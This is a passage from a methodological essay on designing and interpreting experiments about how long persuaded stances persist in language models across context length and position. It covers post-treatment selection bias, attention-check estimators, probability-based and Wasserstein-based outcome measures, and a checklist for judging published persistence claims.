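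Since the neutral rate is 0.24, the stance effect seems to be 0.38 when the model recalls the argument and only 0.03 when it does not. That would mean the stance faded mainly because the model lost access to the argument. This explanation is plausible and fits the link between retrieval and reasoning that Veseli and colleagues found. But the recall check comes after the persuasion, and whatever makes an argument easy to recall may also make B a likely answer.

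The following invented topics produce exactly the same figures, although recall has no effect on the answer:

| Topics | Argument recalled | B if recalled | B if not recalled | B in the neutral arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of them | 90% | 76% | 76% | 40% |
| The other half | 30% | 20% | 20% | 8% |

Three quarters of the conversations that pass the check come from the upper row, so their overall rate of B is 0.62. Most of those that fail come from the lower row, and their rate is 0.27. Subtracting the overall neutral rate of 0.24 from both is also wrong, because the conversations that pass come mostly from topics with a higher neutral rate. When the mixture of topics in the neutral arm matches each group, the stance effect is 0.30 for the conversations that pass and 0.15 for those that fail, instead of 0.38 and 0.03.

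Random assignment to the two arms does not solve this. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) points out that such a split can produce an association even when the treatment changes nobody's outcome. This happens when the treatment influences the variable used for the split and that variable shares causes with the outcome. Comparing passes and failures within each topic and filler set removes the confounding in the table, but it cannot remove differences between individual runs, such as how fully the model restated the argument in its first reply.

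Survey researchers have the same difficulty when they check whether people paid attention to a text. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, derive an estimate of the effect on people who did take it in. In the simplest case, this is the overall effect divided by the share of people who took in the text. For layout 2, this gives 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40.

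The calculation assumes that the argument has no average effect in conversations where the model has lost it, which restatement makes doubtful. It also needs the true share of conversations in which the model retained the argument, and a recall check measures that share imperfectly. If the true share were 75 per cent, the estimate would be 0.32.

Nakamura and Imai show that researchers can recover the true share of people who absorbed a lesson from three separate checks, if the checks' errors are unrelated. Counting only those who pass every check is too strict. In an experiment on spotting false news, about 82 per cent of people got any given one of three questions right, but only 66 per cent got all three right. Nakamura and Imai estimate that more than 66 per cent had absorbed the lesson. In a stance test, researchers could use three checks by asking the model for the argument's main reason,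 one of its examples and its conclusion, each in its own branch.

Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, describe a further trade-off in the timing of survey questions. A question asked before the treatment can change how people react to it, while one asked afterwards may already reflect its effects. Running the recall check and the probe in separate branches keeps the check from influencing the probe, but the persuasion may still affect the recall result. One way to avoid this is to measure beforehand how well the model recalls a neutral passage of the same length, in the same place and with the same filler, because the persuasion cannot have affected that result. However, to find out whether access to the argument sustains the stance, the experimenter has to change that access, for example by blocking attention to the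 argument.

### Choosing an outcome measure

The simplest measure counts conversations in which the model switches from stance A to stance B and stays there (A-B-B), but this can also happen without persuasion. In *Persuasion Propagation*, gpt-4.1-nano changed its stance in 80 per cent of trials that used no persuasion tactic, and the change persisted in 51.5 per cent of all such trials. Appeals to authority raised the persistent share by only about 18 points, to 69.4 per cent. For llama-3.1-8b, the persistent share was 86.7 per cent without a tactic and between 65.8 and 80.6 per cent with one.

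Some reports give the share of flipped conversations that stayed flipped. For gpt-4.1-nano, that share was 77 per cent with appeals to authority and 64 per cent with no tactic. Like the recall split, this comparison selects conversations by something that happened after the persuasion. It compares stances that the persuasion changed with stances that were unstable to begin with.

A rating scale from 1 to 7 can register partial changes, but it has a ceiling and misses any shift too small to change the chosen number.

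**Answer probabilities.** If the model answers in a single token, the experimenter can read the probability of B directly and avoid sampling noise. In an example from Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, this removes two thirds of the variance compared with sampling one answer per question. The method does not suit models that reason before they answer.

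Probabilities can also reach a ceiling. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from forked conversations to track how a persuaded model's views changed. Of these readings, 83.3 per cent were close to one extreme or the other.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, is a poor substitute. At temperature zero, a model always gives its most likely answer. If the rates in the invented data were the model's probabilities on a single topic, the persuaded arm would answer B every time in layout 1 and never in layout 2. The neutral arm would never answer B in either layout, so E would fall from 1 to 0, making a partial loss look total.

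**The targeted persuasion score.** Nguyen and colleagues proposed a score that uses the whole distribution of answers and takes account of how far apart the answers are. For a question q, a context c and a target distribution σ, it is:

TPS = W(p(· | q), σ) − W(p(· | c, q), σ)

Here p is the model's distribution over answers. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of probability moved, multiplied by the distance it moves, that makes one distribution match the other. The experimenter sets the distance between each pair of answers. The score is positive when the context brings the model's answers closer to the target.

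In the basic version, moving probability to the target answer counts as a distance of 1, whichever answer it comes from. The score is the probability of the target with the context minus its probability without the context, and ranges from −1 to 1. On a rating scale, the distance grows with the number of steps between an answer and the target. If the target is 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, the score equals the change in the average rating divided by 6.

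For example, suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 to a rating of 3 and 0.30 to a rating of 4. After the persuasive turns, it gives 0.55 to 3 and 0.45 to 5. The most likely rating is still 3, and the basic score for a target of 7 is zero. But the average rating has risen from 3.3 to 3.9, so the rating version of the score is 0.10.

The score compares the persuasive context with no context, so a single score includes any effect of the filler. Calculating the score in both arms and subtracting one from the other removes that effect. The answer without context appears in both scores and cancels out, and with the basic version of the score, the difference is E in probabilities. If the model's probability of answering B without context is 0.15, the scores in layout 2 are 0.33 and 0.09, and their difference is 0.24.

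Nguyen and colleagues note that the score needs a finite list of answers, so it does not apply directly to free text. They also note that they read only the next token in their experiments, which is unreliable when two answers begin with the same token.

For most stance tests, the best main measure is the probability of B. If the interface doesn't provide it, the best alternative is repeated sampling at the normal temperature. The rating version of the score is worth adding when the expected shift is small.

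### From patterns to conclusions

In the table, "equivalent" means that the 90 per cent interval for the difference lies inside a margin chosen in advance, and "lower" means that the 95 per cent interval excludes zero.

| Pattern | Permitted conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| E is lower in layout 2 than in layout 3 | Moving the persuasion from the end to the start weakens the stance effect, and total length does not explain it | Whether distance, lead or relative position is responsible |
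| E is lower in layouts 2 and 3 than in layout 1, and 2 and 3 are equivalent | Filler weakens the effect on either side | Whether length does this, or lead and distance do it equally |
| E is lower in layout 4 than in both 2 and 3 | The middle is a weak position | Whether the model fails to find the argument or to apply it |
| E is equivalent in all five layouts | The effect withstands these lengths and positions | Retrieval, restatement or a change of attitude |
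| E is level over distance, but falls once neutral text replaces the model's own statements | Restatement helps to sustain the stance | How much the argument contributes at shorter distances |
| E falls with one filler and is equivalent with another | Distance alone does not explain the fall | Which feature of the filler matters |
| E falls in rates but is equivalent in log-odds | The two arms give more similar answers | Whether the persuasion lost any strength |
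| The 95 per cent interval includes zero and the 90 per cent interval extends past the margin | None | Whether there is a difference that matters |
| B is more common when the model recalls the argument | Recall and the stance occur together | Whether recall sustains the stance |

A reader can judge a published claim about persistence by asking these questions:

1. Is there a neutral arm at every distance, with the same filler as the persuaded arm?
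2. Does at least one comparison change the distance while keeping the context length fixed?
3. Did earlier probes or requests for commitment leave extra statements of B in the conversation?
4. Does the result hold with more than one set of filler texts and more than one wording of the probe?
5. Did the authors test the difference between stance effects, using topics as the independent units?
6. Does the fall appear in log-odds as well as in rates?
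7. If the claim is that nothing changed, did the authors set a margin in advance, and does the interval lie inside it?
8. Does the conclusion depend on conversations selected after the persuasion, such as those that flipped or passed a recall check?
9. Do the tested distances reach the lengths that the claim covers?
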